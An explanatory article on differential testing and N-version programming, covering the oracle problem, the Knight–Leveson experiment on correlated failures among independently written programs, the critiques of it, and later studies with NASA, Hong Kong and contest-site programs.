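# Correlated failures across independent implementations and the limits of differential testing

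## Comparing implementations to find bugs

Differential testing is a method of finding software bugs by running two or more programs that should behave alike on the same input and comparing their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program may have a bug, and someone investigates. If they match, the tester moves on to the next input. *SmartOracle* (2026), a paper on sorting the results of such tests, lists C compilers, database systems, cryptography libraries and JavaScript engines among the usual targets, with randomly generated inputs.

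The great attraction of comparing implementations is that nobody has to know the right answer beforehand. But the comparison misses a bug when every program gives the same wrong answer, so how much it can find depends on how often programs by different authors go wrong in the same way. Engineers relied on this being rare for some years before anyone tested it properly. The question has come back now that researchers have language models write several programs for one task and compare them.

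### The oracle problem

A test needs an input and an *oracle*, which is whatever decides whether the output is right. The oracle can be a list of expected results, a person working out the answer by hand, or a second program. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, where an oracle is easy to find because everyone knows the right answers. For most real programs, nobody knows the answers in advance, and working them out by hand is laborious. Testers call this the oracle problem. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) observes that the problem is worse when a machine generates the tests, because a person checking the result has to trace by hand what the computer will do.

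A crash is easy to recognise as a failure, whatever the right output was. Fuzzers, which feed a program enormous numbers of generated inputs, rely on such signals. They report a failure when the program crashes, hangs or sets off a sanitizer (an added check that catches, for example, illegal use of memory). *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) classes these signals as implicit oracles. They need no description of what the program should do, but they miss faults that produce a wrong answer without any of these signals.

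Looking only for crashes leaves a large gap in security testing. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) lists authentication bypasses, business logic flaws and side-channel leaks among the important vulnerabilities that cause no crash. A login page can admit the wrong person without crashing. Of the twelve systems in the survey that make substantial use of feedback from the program under test, only two had an oracle designed for security. The others would detect a security bug only if it also caused a visible failure.

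Testers can judge an output without knowing the right one. An assertion is a condition that any right output must meet. For example, a year that the function reports as a leap year must be divisible by 4. A metamorphic relation links the outputs of two runs. For instance, running the function twice on the same year must give the same answer. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), an essay by a researcher in compiler testing, describes such relations as partial specifications. It gives a cleverer example from testing SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. A tester who knows that two formulas are satisfiable can fuse them into one and know what the solver should answer.

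Simple checks of this kind miss many bugs. A leap-year function that omits the century rule reports 1900 as a leap year. It still passes both the assertion and the metamorphic relation, because 1900 is divisible by 4 and the function gives the same answer every time. Comparing its output for 1900 with that of a second function, written by a programmer who remembered the rule, exposes the bug.

### Three parsers for one format

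Suppose a file format has a one-page *specification*, the document that defines what a program must do. Each record is a byte that gives a length, *n*, followed by *n* bytes of data. A parser must return the data and reject any record with more or fewer than *n* bytes after the length. Three teams each write a parser from this page without talking to one another. Their parsers, A, B and C, are three implementations, or *versions*, of the specification.

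Team A leaves out the check for surplus bytes. The omission is a *fault*, a defect in the program text. It does no harm on most inputs. Given the length 3 followed by "cat", parser A correctly returns "cat". Given the length 3 followed by "cats", it returns "cat" again, although the specification requires it to reject the input. This is a *failure*, a wrong output on a particular input. A fault causes failures only on inputs that reach it, so a program can pass many tests with its faults intact. Parser A doesn't crash on the surplus "s" but silently ignores it, and in a malicious file the ignored bytes might be something a virus scanner should have seen.

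If parsers B and C reject the record, the three outputs do not match. A *differential oracle* reports a possible bug when implementations of one specification give different outputs for the same input, so it reports one here. It does not identify which parser is wrong, and somebody has to read the one-page specification to determine that.

Parser B might also have a fault that makes it fail on "cats", as A does. When two or more versions fail on the same input, this is a *coincident failure*, whether or not their wrong outputs match. Parser B might ignore the length byte and return "cats" where A returns "cat". If team B instead left out the same check as team A, both parsers would return "cat". This is an *identical wrong output*, and a tester comparing only A and B would not detect it.

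### Voting and comparing

*N-version programming* runs N versions of a program together in the finished system, where a component called the voter collects their outputs and picks the majority one. Differential testing compares the versions before release to find bugs so they can be fixed. Voting works only if most versions are right, whereas comparison can expose a bug when just one version differs. The record containing "cats" shows how large the gap between these requirements is.

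| Parser A | Parser B | Parser C | Majority vote | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" (wrong) | reject | reject | reject, which is right | reports a difference |
| "cat" (wrong) | "cats" (wrong) | reject | no majority | reports a difference |
| "cat" (wrong) | "cat" (wrong) | reject | "cat", which is wrong | reports a difference |
| "cat" (wrong) | "cat" (wrong) | "cat" (wrong) | "cat", which is wrong | reports nothing |

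In the third row, only parser C is right, and the voter discards its answer. A tester who sees the same three outputs notices the difference, checks the specification, and finds two bugs. Comparison fails only in the last row. It would work even if all three parsers were wrong, as long as their answers differed.

This makes testing look much safer than voting, and it is safer in terms of which failures it can reveal. But testing relies on a person to decide which output is correct, whereas a voter must deliver an answer while the system is running, with nobody available to read the specification. Testers who simply assume the majority is right run the same risk as a voter. McKeeman suggested measuring the quality of competing compilers on that assumption, by counting how often each one departs from the majority. The makers of a failing compiler could then fix it "or prove the majority wrong".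 In the third row of the table, the only team that had made no mistake would have to prove the majority wrong.

Implementations can also differ without any of them having a bug. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026), which uses comparison to choose among programs written by a language model, states the usual rule that if implementations of one specification give different outputs, at least one must contain a bug, and if they agree, they are probably correct. The first half holds only where the specification allows a single correct output. McKeeman pointed out that the C standard leaves some constructs undefined or up to the compiler, so two compilers can differ and both be correct. When his system found a difference, it therefore regenerated the test program with a check in place of each arithmetic operator, and discarded the test if the program broke the standard.

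Most of the work is still filtering out false alarms. According to *SmartOracle*, common differential oracles flag any difference in printed output, crashes or error codes, and most of what they flag in a typical run needs no fix. *Chai* (2026), a system that tests cryptographic libraries against each other, reruns every disagreement to see whether it recurs, reduces the input to the smallest one that still produces the disagreement, and then assigns it a class such as "vulnerability" or "ambiguity".

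Testers put far less work into examining agreements than disagreements. McKeeman's system kept a test if the compiler under test crashed or looped, or if the compiled programs gave different results, and discarded it otherwise. This was sensible because he was running millions of tests. But it means that somebody spends an hour on a false alarm, while a test that produces the same wrong output from every compiler is discarded, leaving no record to check later.

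### Early uses, and the assumption behind them

People checked calculations by comparing them long before computer programs existed. Charles Babbage, the designer of the first mechanical computers, described how skilled calculators produced the French government's great logarithm tables by comparing two sets of independently computed results. *The Calculating Engine*, an 1834 article in the *Edinburgh Review*, describes a similar check on Taylor's *Logarithms*, an English work of 1792. Project Gutenberg lists the article under Babbage's name, while *Automatic Computation* credits it to Dionysius Lardner. A French calculator had prepared his own tables without knowing of Taylor's, and comparing the two revealed nineteen errors in Taylor, eighteen of them mistakes in carrying a digit. Babbage also warned in a letter that errors in printed tables were especially dangerous because "independent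 computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors", using "computers" to mean people who did calculations.

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming in 1977–78. They modeled it on triple modular redundancy, a hardware technique that takes the majority output of three copies of a component. Every copy of a program contains the same faults, so N-version programming uses versions written by separate teams. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that this would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two or more versions.

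Industry took up the idea within a few years, mostly with two versions. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes some of the systems then in use. The slat and flap control system of the Airbus A310 ran two programs on different microprocessors and continuously compared their outputs. If these differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew had backup procedures for flying on and landing safely. Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs to control points, signals and traffic around Gothenburg. When the two gave different results, the signals turned red.

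Two versions cannot produce a majority, so neither system voted. Both compared outputs as a tester does, but in live operation, and switched to a state known to be safe when the outputs disagreed. A railway has such a state because a stopped train is rarely a danger. A controller that has to keep delivering an answer does not, so it needs at least three versions and a vote. Muehlboeck and Henzinger have since proposed a general form of comparison during operation, called differential monitoring, in which a second program replaces a written specification as the check on the first. All of these designs miss a wrong output that every version produces, so if both Gothenburg programs had wrongly cleared the same train, the signal would have stayed green.

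Differential testing became a named method later, with McKeeman's work on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. His system generated random C programs and fed each one to several compilers. At the generator's more advanced levels, the programs compiled and ran. The tests exposed new bugs every day, mostly in the compilers he had brought in for comparison. One compiler, for example, treated `if (1.1)` as false.

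Voting and comparison both assume that separately written programs seldom make the same mistake. The strong form of this assumption is *failure independence*, meaning that one version's failure on a randomly chosen input does not change the probability that another fails on it. Under independence, a system of three versions would be much more reliable than any one of them. Suppose each version fails with probability *p* = 0.001. A voter can lack a correct majority only if two or more versions fail together, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about three in a million. Comparison can miss a failure only if all three versions fail, which has probability *p*³, or one in a billion.

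Some advocates drew sweeping conclusions from such calculations. In 1984, Avizienis suggested that combining versions that had not been verified or tested might both cut costs and raise reliability. Knight and Leveson report a proposal to skip elaborate development procedures and buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

A more consequential argument for dual programming was that it would make testing easier. Working out the correct output for a real-time control program is slow and expensive. With two versions, testers could instead run both on a very large number of cases and accept the output as correct whenever the versions agreed, on the assumption that two programs are unlikely to contain identical faults. Knight and Leveson call this a common argument, and two early experiments applied it, one by Ramamoorthy and colleagues and the other by Dahll and Lahti. Both groups were working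 on methods for nuclear reactor safety systems. Ramamoorthy's group took more care than most, writing two independent formal specifications and proving them consistent before the next stage of development. But both groups checked outputs only by comparing the two versions, so they recorded a success even when both versions gave the same wrong answer.

An experiment that scores versions by comparing them with each other cannot test whether they fail independently, because the scoring is valid only if they do. Knight and Leveson instead scored each of 27 versions against a separately validated reference program, and found that versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

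## The Knight–Leveson experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, asked students in graduate and final-year computer science classes at their universities to write the same program. They received nine versions from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine, ran all 27 on a million random inputs, and counted the inputs on which two or more versions failed.

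### The launch interceptor program

The students wrote the decision-making part of an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program received up to 100 radar echoes, as points on a plane, along with a set of parameters, and had to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute (RTI) had already used it in an experiment with three versions. RTI had run into ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to their students.

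The specification lists fifteen launch conditions, most of them about geometry. One holds if two consecutive points are farther apart than a given length. Another holds if three consecutive points do not fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program works out which conditions hold and combines them in pairs with "and" or "or", depending on another input. This gives a 15-by-15 table of true-or-false values, which the program reduces to one value per row. It launches only if all fifteen values are true.

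Each version produced 225 + 15 + 1 = 241 results for each input. A version failed on an input if any of these results differed from the reference program's, or if it raised an error, such as taking the square root of a negative number. Under this strict rule, a version could make the right launch decision and still fail.

### How the students worked

The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the project with one another. They could consult any book, since two companies writing the same program might well use the same geometry text. They e-mailed their questions about the specification, and if a question revealed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. They all wrote in Pascal, using one compiler at Virginia and another at Irvine. Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging.

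Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program because a single test would have tended to remove the same faults from every version, and they were looking for shared faults.

Computers round their results, so two correct programs that do the same calculation in a different order can get slightly different numbers. RTI had found that these differences could make a correct version appear to fail. The students therefore received a function that compares two numbers to six significant digits, and had to use it for every comparison of real numbers.

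The reference program, which Knight and Leveson called the gold program, was a twenty-eighth version. RTI had written it in FORTRAN and run it on several million test cases. The Virginia group translated it into Pascal and reviewed the translation line by line. The experiment therefore compared implementations, with one program trusted above the others, and a fault common to all 28 would have gone unnoticed. Knight and Leveson thought such a fault very unlikely, and pointed out that it would only have strengthened their conclusion, since it would have meant still more shared failures.

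The tests ran on fifteen computers between May and September 1984. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million inputs would represent about twenty years of service.

### What failed, and what failed together

Most of the programs were more reliable than the students who wrote them had estimated. Those estimates ranged from 75% to 100%. In the tests, 23 of the 27 versions gave the right results on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six never failed. The worst, version 22, failed 9,656 times, which is just under 1% of the inputs and just over half of all the failures in the experiment.

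On 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed.

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis had turned up at both universities, which suggests that classmates did not make the same mistakes just because they had learned from the same lecturers. Version 3 from Virginia and version 20 from Irvine failed together 325 times. Independent versions with the same individual failure rates would have failed together about twice. Version 8, also from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20 failed on all of those inputs. Version 7 failed 71 times, always together with both version 12 and version 14 from Irvine.

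No more than eight versions failed on any input, so at least nineteen were always right. A tester comparing all 27 outputs would therefore have seen a difference on every input where any version failed. But few projects can afford 27 versions. The counts in the table imply that when one of two randomly chosen versions failed, the other also failed a little under 2% of the time, on average. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about 0.05%.

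The low figure of two percent depends heavily on version 22, which failed alone on at least 8,401 inputs, where any partner would have exposed it. A tester who picked versions 8 and 20 would have been far worse off, since version 20 was wrong whenever version 8 was. The experiment recorded only that versions failed on the same input, not whether all their wrong results matched, so the published counts don't show how many of these shared failures a comparison would have missed. There is some reason for pessimism, though, because each of the 241 results is either true or false. Two versions that are wrong about the same result must therefore give the same wrong answer.

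### Testing for independence

Versions can fail on the same input by chance even if their failures are independent. To show dependence, Knight and Leveson had to work out how many joint failures chance alone would produce.

They began with each version's observed failure rate. Version 22, for example, has a failure probability of 0.009656. Because the inputs were random, they could treat this probability as the same for every input. If the versions fail independently, the chance that none of them fails on a given input is the product of their chances of success:

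P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

For exactly one version to fail, one of the factors changes from success to failure while the others stay as they are. Adding up the 27 ways in which this can happen gives:

P₁ = P₀p₁/(1 − p₁) + P₀p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + P₀p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)

Whatever probability remains is the chance that more than one version fails:

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

The published failure counts, put into these formulas, give the following predictions for a million inputs.

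| Versions failing on an input | Predicted under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| Exactly one | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two or more | 127 | 1,255 |

Joint failures were about ten times as common as expected by chance. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) repeats the calculation and also gets 127. There were also more inputs than predicted on which no version failed, because the total number of failures is the same in both columns and clustered failures fall on fewer inputs.

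The remaining step is to check whether a gap of this size could be luck. If K is the number of inputs with joint failures and n is the number of inputs, independence implies that K follows a binomial distribution, the same distribution that describes the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. With n as large as a million, Knight and Leveson approximated it by a normal distribution and calculated:

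z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more))

The statistic z measures how many standard deviations separate the observed count from the expected one. Here the gap is about 1,128 and one standard deviation is about 11. The published value of z is 100.51, and the published failure table gives about 100.2, a discrepancy too small to matter. A value above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% confidence level. Shape of Code notes that the normal approximation is unreliable when the failure probability is close to zero, but that the gap here is so large that a more exact method would also reject independence.

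A large z shows that the versions were not independent, but not how much the dependence reduced the benefit of voting. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single version failed with an average probability of 0.0007, and a voting system of three versions with a probability of 0.00004. Voting therefore cut the failure rate to roughly a seventeenth. If the versions had failed independently, the same failure counts would have given a rate of about 0.000001. Assuming independence would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of almost forty.

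### Two mistakes that several students made

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults in the program text. The number of faults in a version was a poor guide to how often it failed. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times.

Some faults were ordinary slips. One student's program passed a function the *y* coordinate of the wrong point and failed 1,297 of the million tests. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson describe were subtler and came from misunderstanding the mathematics.

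Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic because the cosine decreases steadily between 0 and 180 degrees, but the cosine changes very slowly near both ends of that range. For example, 3.1411 radians and π (180 degrees) differ in the fifth significant digit, so the supplied comparison function can tell them apart. Their cosines are about −0.9999999 and −1, which are the same when rounded to six digits, so a program that compares cosines treats the two angles as equal.

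This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Two programs can contain the same mistake and still rarely fail together if the mistake matters only in borderline cases and the rest of the code differs.

The other shared fault was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by choosing one point as the vertex and measuring the angle that the other two make with it. For the points (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), the angle is zero if the vertex is (0,0), because the other points lie in the same direction, but 180 degrees if the vertex is (1,0), because they lie in opposite directions. More than one student checked only for zero.

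This omission made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the two programs used the result in different algorithms. The first version also failed in all 37 of those cases. So two versions with very different failure rates can still be wrong on the same input, leaving a tester with no correct answer to compare against.

Knight and Leveson attributed the faulty cosine comparison to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis, and the missing case at 180 degrees to a lack of understanding of geometry. In their opinion, none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity, inconsistency or omission in the specification, which had already been through one experiment and a revision.

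About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, which Knight and Leveson found surprisingly high. They suggested two explanations. The first is that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. The students' questionnaires support this, since they gave very similar answers about which parts had caused them the most trouble. The second is that programmers may make many individual mistakes, but compilers and testing catch most of those and leave the shared misconceptions behind. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment could not distinguish between them because nobody recorded the faults that the students removed before handing in their programs.

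### Were the failures real?

ORA, an outside research company, criticized how the experiment decided what counted as a failure. *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) describes ORA's attempt to prove the correctness of another group's programs for the same specification. ORA objected that a version could disagree with the gold program simply because of rounding. If there are two reasonable ways to calculate a condition and the gold program uses one, all the versions that use the other will disagree with it on the same borderline inputs. The experiment will then record correlated failures in programs that contain no fault.

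ORA applied this to the cosine comparison. To find the angle between three points, a program usually calculates the cosine and then converts it into an angle. ORA saw no numerical reason to prefer that conversion to taking the cosine of the other angle. It also faulted the specification for saying what to do when two points coincide but giving inadequate guidance for points that nearly coincide, where a tiny rounding error can change an angle completely. ORA proposed running the gold program several times with small random changes to the numbers being compared, and accepting a version's output if it matched any of the results.

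That would have been a better procedure. The six-digit comparison function reduces the rounding problem but cannot remove it, since two nearly equal results can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. But the objection doesn't overturn the main result. The cosine fault, the objection's best example, accounts for only eight of the 1,255 joint failures. Forgetting the case of 180 degrees is a plain error of geometry. ORA itself thought that real faults were probably often correlated, because many programmers would choose the same unsuitable formula. It found a clear case of bad geometry in the programs it examined, which always measured the circle through all three points, even though the smallest circle containing them is smaller when the triangle has an obtuse angle.

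*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) maps the inputs on which two faults from the experiment cause failures, varying two coordinates, which run from −40 to 40, and holding everything else fixed. One failure region was large enough to map in steps of 0.2, while the other needed steps of 0.000001. Neither region contained any correct results. Rounding might explain the smaller region, but it is a poor explanation for the larger one. The experiment therefore probably contained both borderline disagreements and genuine errors, and nobody has published a count that separates them.

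### Different mistakes, same inputs

The fuller study of the faults appeared more than five years after the tests. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, such as the missing case at 180 degrees. Most people who worry about N-version programming have this kind of shared failure in mind.

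Knight and Leveson also found that apparently different errors, made in working out different parts of the solution, produced correlated failures. This puzzled them at first, because the faults were sometimes in completely unrelated parts of the programs. The failures were correlated because some special inputs are difficult for several parts of the calculation at once. For instance, three radar echoes in a straight line can cause failures both in a program that measures angles and in one that divides by the area of the triangle they form, which is zero.

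This finding weakens the argument that separately developed versions will fail separately if they have no mistake in common. In this experiment, a review that compared the source code of two versions and found no shared mistake would not have shown that they would fail separately. Brilliant and colleagues built a formal model of the effect and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce it.

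### The advocates object

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis, the co-inventor of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. In general, they argued that the experiment had tested a careless form of the method. Avizienis wrote that the results measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson answered the objections one by one, about five years after their first paper.

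Critics objected that the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson accepted this limitation but replied that it applied to the critics' experiments too. Avizienis had stressed that his own programmers were paid and worked in pairs through a twelve-week summer, but Knight and Leveson saw no reason why these conditions would stop people from making the same mistakes. They also cited an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose faults produced failures correlated with those of a Virginia student who had none. They suggested that students might make more varied mistakes than professionals. Neither side had data comparing the two groups, so the question stayed open.

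Avizienis and Lyu objected that the program was too small, contrasting Knight and Leveson's six-page specification and 327-line program with their own 64 pages and at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that their Pascal versions averaged 554 lines, that the Pascal program in the other experiment had 491 executable statements, and that both were tiny beside the 50,000 to 100,000 lines of a medium-sized program. They said their specification was short because it left out all advice on how to do the calculation. The longer document prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, which in their view made the resulting programs nearly identical in design. Avizienis's own group had concluded that it had overspecified part of the problem.

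The small size of the programs is still a fair reason to doubt that the result generalizes. Knight and Leveson acknowledged in their original paper that it might not extend to other programs, and that it covered only the duplication of small pieces of a large system. But this limitation is not evidence that larger programs would behave better.

Joseph criticized the development method, writing that the students had followed no standards and that N-version programming "does not mean low quality versions". Knight and Leveson replied that the students could choose their own methods and that the result was good. The average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though they admitted that this comparison might be unfair because Kelly may have chosen his 100 test inputs to be difficult. They also argued that they had followed Avizienis's own published definition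 of N-version programming, which asked for versions written independently.

Critics argued that the testing was inadequate, taking the 200-case acceptance test to be the only testing the programs had received. In fact the students had tested their own programs first, and the acceptance test checked that each version was fit for the experiment. The million inputs simulated use of the finished programs, not testing before release. Knight and Leveson also cited a later study by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing of eight versions was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Their explanation is that people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write the programs.

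Avizienis objected that the experiment had no rules to keep the programmers apart. Knight and Leveson answered that their rules were in the paper and were the same as his. They added that some of the programmers were strangers 3,000 miles apart, and that all the correlated failures involved versions from both universities. This is probably their most convincing answer, because any leak between students would mostly have affected people in the same building.

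Two versions can fail on the same input and still give different wrong answers. Joseph objected that the experiment counted a three-version system as failing whenever two versions failed, even if their outputs differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot produce an answer has also failed. Otherwise, a program that stopped on every run would count as perfectly reliable. They also recounted the votes separately for each of the 241 results and reported the same outcome.

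That settles the matter for voting. Joseph's distinction matters more to a tester, because a comparison will reveal two wrong outputs that differ. But the recount is also a problem for testers. If the figures matched exactly, then whenever two versions in a group of three failed together, they gave the same wrong answer for at least one result. They might have differed elsewhere among the 241 results, but a tester who looked only at the launch decision would have had fewer chances to notice.

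**Other experiments had found no such problem.** Avizienis, Lyu and a colleague had produced six versions in six languages at UCLA. They reported only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance, and one more pair among the five that later testing found. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted faults, whereas independence concerns failures, and had published no failure rates that could be used to test independence. The 1990 analysis strengthens this point, since faults that look unrelated can cause failures on the same inputs. Identical faults also made up a much larger share of the faults found after acceptance than of those found before, as one would expect if ordinary testing removes individual slips and leaves common mistakes.

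Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for the one program they studied, and they advised against relying on N-version programming in critical systems where the reliability calculation assumed independence. The advice mattered because aviation regulators expect a critical system to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and nobody can test a program for that long. Their experiment showed that multiplying together the failure rates of separate versions to reach such a figure can give a badly wrong answer.

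Avizienis had also complained that the word "experiment" was misleading, because it implied a procedure that others could repeat. Knight and Leveson had published the procedure and the full specification, and they reported that a NASA group including Kelly, one of their critics, had reached the same conclusion with another set of programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents instead of students, and again found far more joint failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

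## Later experiments with human programmers

Knight and Leveson studied one small program, so their result might not hold for others. It also left open whether redundancy is worth having. People in this debate often run three claims together:

- Separately written versions do not fail independently.
- Several versions still fail less often than one, on average.
- Several versions are worth more than the same money spent on one.

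In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) treat dependence between versions' failures as established. They see clear evidence that using several versions still gives some gain in reliability, but report no agreement about the size of that gain, defined here as the failure rate of one version divided by that of the group. Someone who accepts both points could still prefer to spend the whole budget on a single program.

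### NASA's twenty programs

In 1985, NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored a larger experiment. Twenty teams of two at four American universities wrote the same program, which estimates the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight accelerometers. Some of these sensors may be broken, so the program also has to work out which to ignore. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) is the main analysis.

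The finished programs went through 75 acceptance tests, 1,196 certification tests and then more than 900,000 further inputs. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that up to eight versions failed on the same input, and that only seven of the twenty passed every test. Bishop (1995) counts ten fault-free versions in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, and neither paper explains the difference.

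*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) divides the NASA results by sensor state. For each state, it compares the average failure rate of a single version with the average failure rate of a majority vote across all possible groups of three versions.

| Sensors already broken | Another breaks during the run | One version, failures per million | Vote of three, failures per million | Gain |
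|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 0 | yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
| 1 | no | 38 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 1 | yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
| 2 | no | 83 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 2 | yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |

Voting helped in all six states, but by a factor of less than five in four of them. Bishop gives an overall average of about four, well below the 19 that Littlewood and colleagues calculate from the Knight–Leveson data.

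The table also shows that the failures were dependent. If they were independent, a majority vote of three versions would fail with probability at most 3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is the average failure rate of one version. With every sensor working, this limit is about 16 failures in a billion, but the observed rate was 17 in a million, roughly a thousand times higher. In each of the four states with a small gain, the vote's failure rate was at least 200 times the limit.

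In the other two states the observed rate is just below the limit, so this calculation can neither detect dependence there nor establish independence. One fault in one version caused more than half of all the failures in the experiment, and when failures are that concentrated, the rate expected under independence is well below the limit.

The vote failed 17 or 18 times in a million in all three states where no sensor broke during the run, although the failure rate for a single version ranged from 38 to 83 per million. A fault that several versions share would produce a minimum rate like this, because voting cannot remove it.

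Bishop attributes most of the joint failures to nearly identical faults, which arose when programmers misunderstood the specification or the problem. But two quite different faults also made versions fail together. Both were in the module that identifies broken sensors and tended to cause failures when a sensor's status changed. Knight and Leveson had also found different faults that caused joint failures in their programs.

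Individual groups differed widely from the average. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of the possible groups of three masked every failure, while about 10% cut the failure rate by a fifth or less. A project builds only one group, and nobody can tell beforehand how well it will mask failures.

### Better specifications and stricter rules

Later experiments with tighter control over development produced larger gains in reliability. In a flight control project by the University of Iowa and the avionics company Rockwell, teams followed a protocol for reporting problems in the specification, and the coordinator sent every correction to all of them. After the first of two acceptance tests, seven of the twelve versions had no known faults, and an average group of three was about 13 times as reliable as one version. If the voter could also correct errors while the programs were running,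 the group was about 58 times as reliable. Bishop credits the improvement largely to better programs, which had fewer common faults.

In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote new versions of the NASA program from a corrected specification. Cai and colleagues ran the programs on 100,000 random inputs. Only four versions failed, and on 57 inputs two of them failed together. Every joint failure involved version 34, a poorly organized program that contained hard-coded results for particular test cases.

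Cai and colleagues put the gain from a vote of three at about 15,000 by their simplest method and at 900 to 20,000 by a more elaborate one. These figures look much too high, because both methods divide the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three, as if each joint failure affected only one group. Any two versions appear together in 32 groups, and their joint failure defeats the vote in all 32. Counting every affected group gives about 0.3 failures per 100,000 inputs, against 139 for one version, a gain of about 460. Their figure of 80 to 330 for the NASA programs probably contains a similar error, since it is far above Bishop's four.

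The Hong Kong counts also show that dependence can help a tester by making versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together, although independence predicts about 17 joint failures, because their faults mostly took effect in different sensor states. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, compared with about eight predicted. Over all pairs, there were 57 joint failures, slightly fewer than the roughly 63 predicted. With only four failing versions, this is weak evidence about programs in general.

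### Thousands of programs from a contest site

None of these experiments had more than a few dozen versions. Meine van der Meulen, then a researcher at City University in London, found far more on the UVa Online Judge, a website that sets programming problems and automatically marks submitted solutions. Miguel Revilla, who ran the site, gave him about 2.5 million submissions to some 1,500 problems. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (2008), by van der Meulen and Revilla, analyzes 36,123 programs written to one specification.

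The doctoral thesis *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) describes the method and applies it to more than sixty problems. For each problem, van der Meulen chose a correct program as the reference and ran the others on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs in most cases. He kept only each author's first submission, because one person's successive attempts tend to share faults, and dropped programs that got every input wrong.

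He then calculated how often two randomly chosen programs fail on the same input. This measure is slightly pessimistic for differential testing because it includes joint failures in which the wrong answers differ, which a differential tester would detect.

Failures were close to independent for unreliable programs. Pairs of reliable programs failed about a hundred times less often than single programs, averaged across the problems, so when one program failed, its partner also failed roughly 1% of the time. The figure in the Knight–Leveson experiment was a little under 2%, a similar result from a very different group of programmers.

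Mistakes also clustered in the contest data. Van der Meulen sorted the 8,069 wrong first submissions to the "3n+1" problem into 1,012 groups, with the programs in each group failing on exactly the same inputs. Only a few groups contained many programs. Pairing programs written in different languages (C, C++ and Pascal) added little to the gain.

These are the strongest statistics available on human programmers, but the programs are tiny. The C and C++ solutions to "3n+1" averaged 37 lines. The programmers were unsupervised and probably mostly students, and van der Meulen acknowledges that debugging by repeated submission to an automatic judge is unusual. His results therefore support the first two claims for small, well-defined problems, but don't show whether they hold for large systems.

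### How reliability changes the gain

Suppose two programs each fail with probability *p*, and let *c* be the probability that the second fails on an input where the first has failed. Both fail with probability *p* × *c*, so using the pair instead of one program reduces the failure probability by a factor of 1/*c*. If failures were independent, *c* would equal *p*, and the gain would be larger for more reliable programs. It would be 100 for two programs that each fail once in 100 runs, and 10,000 for two that each fail once in 10,000.

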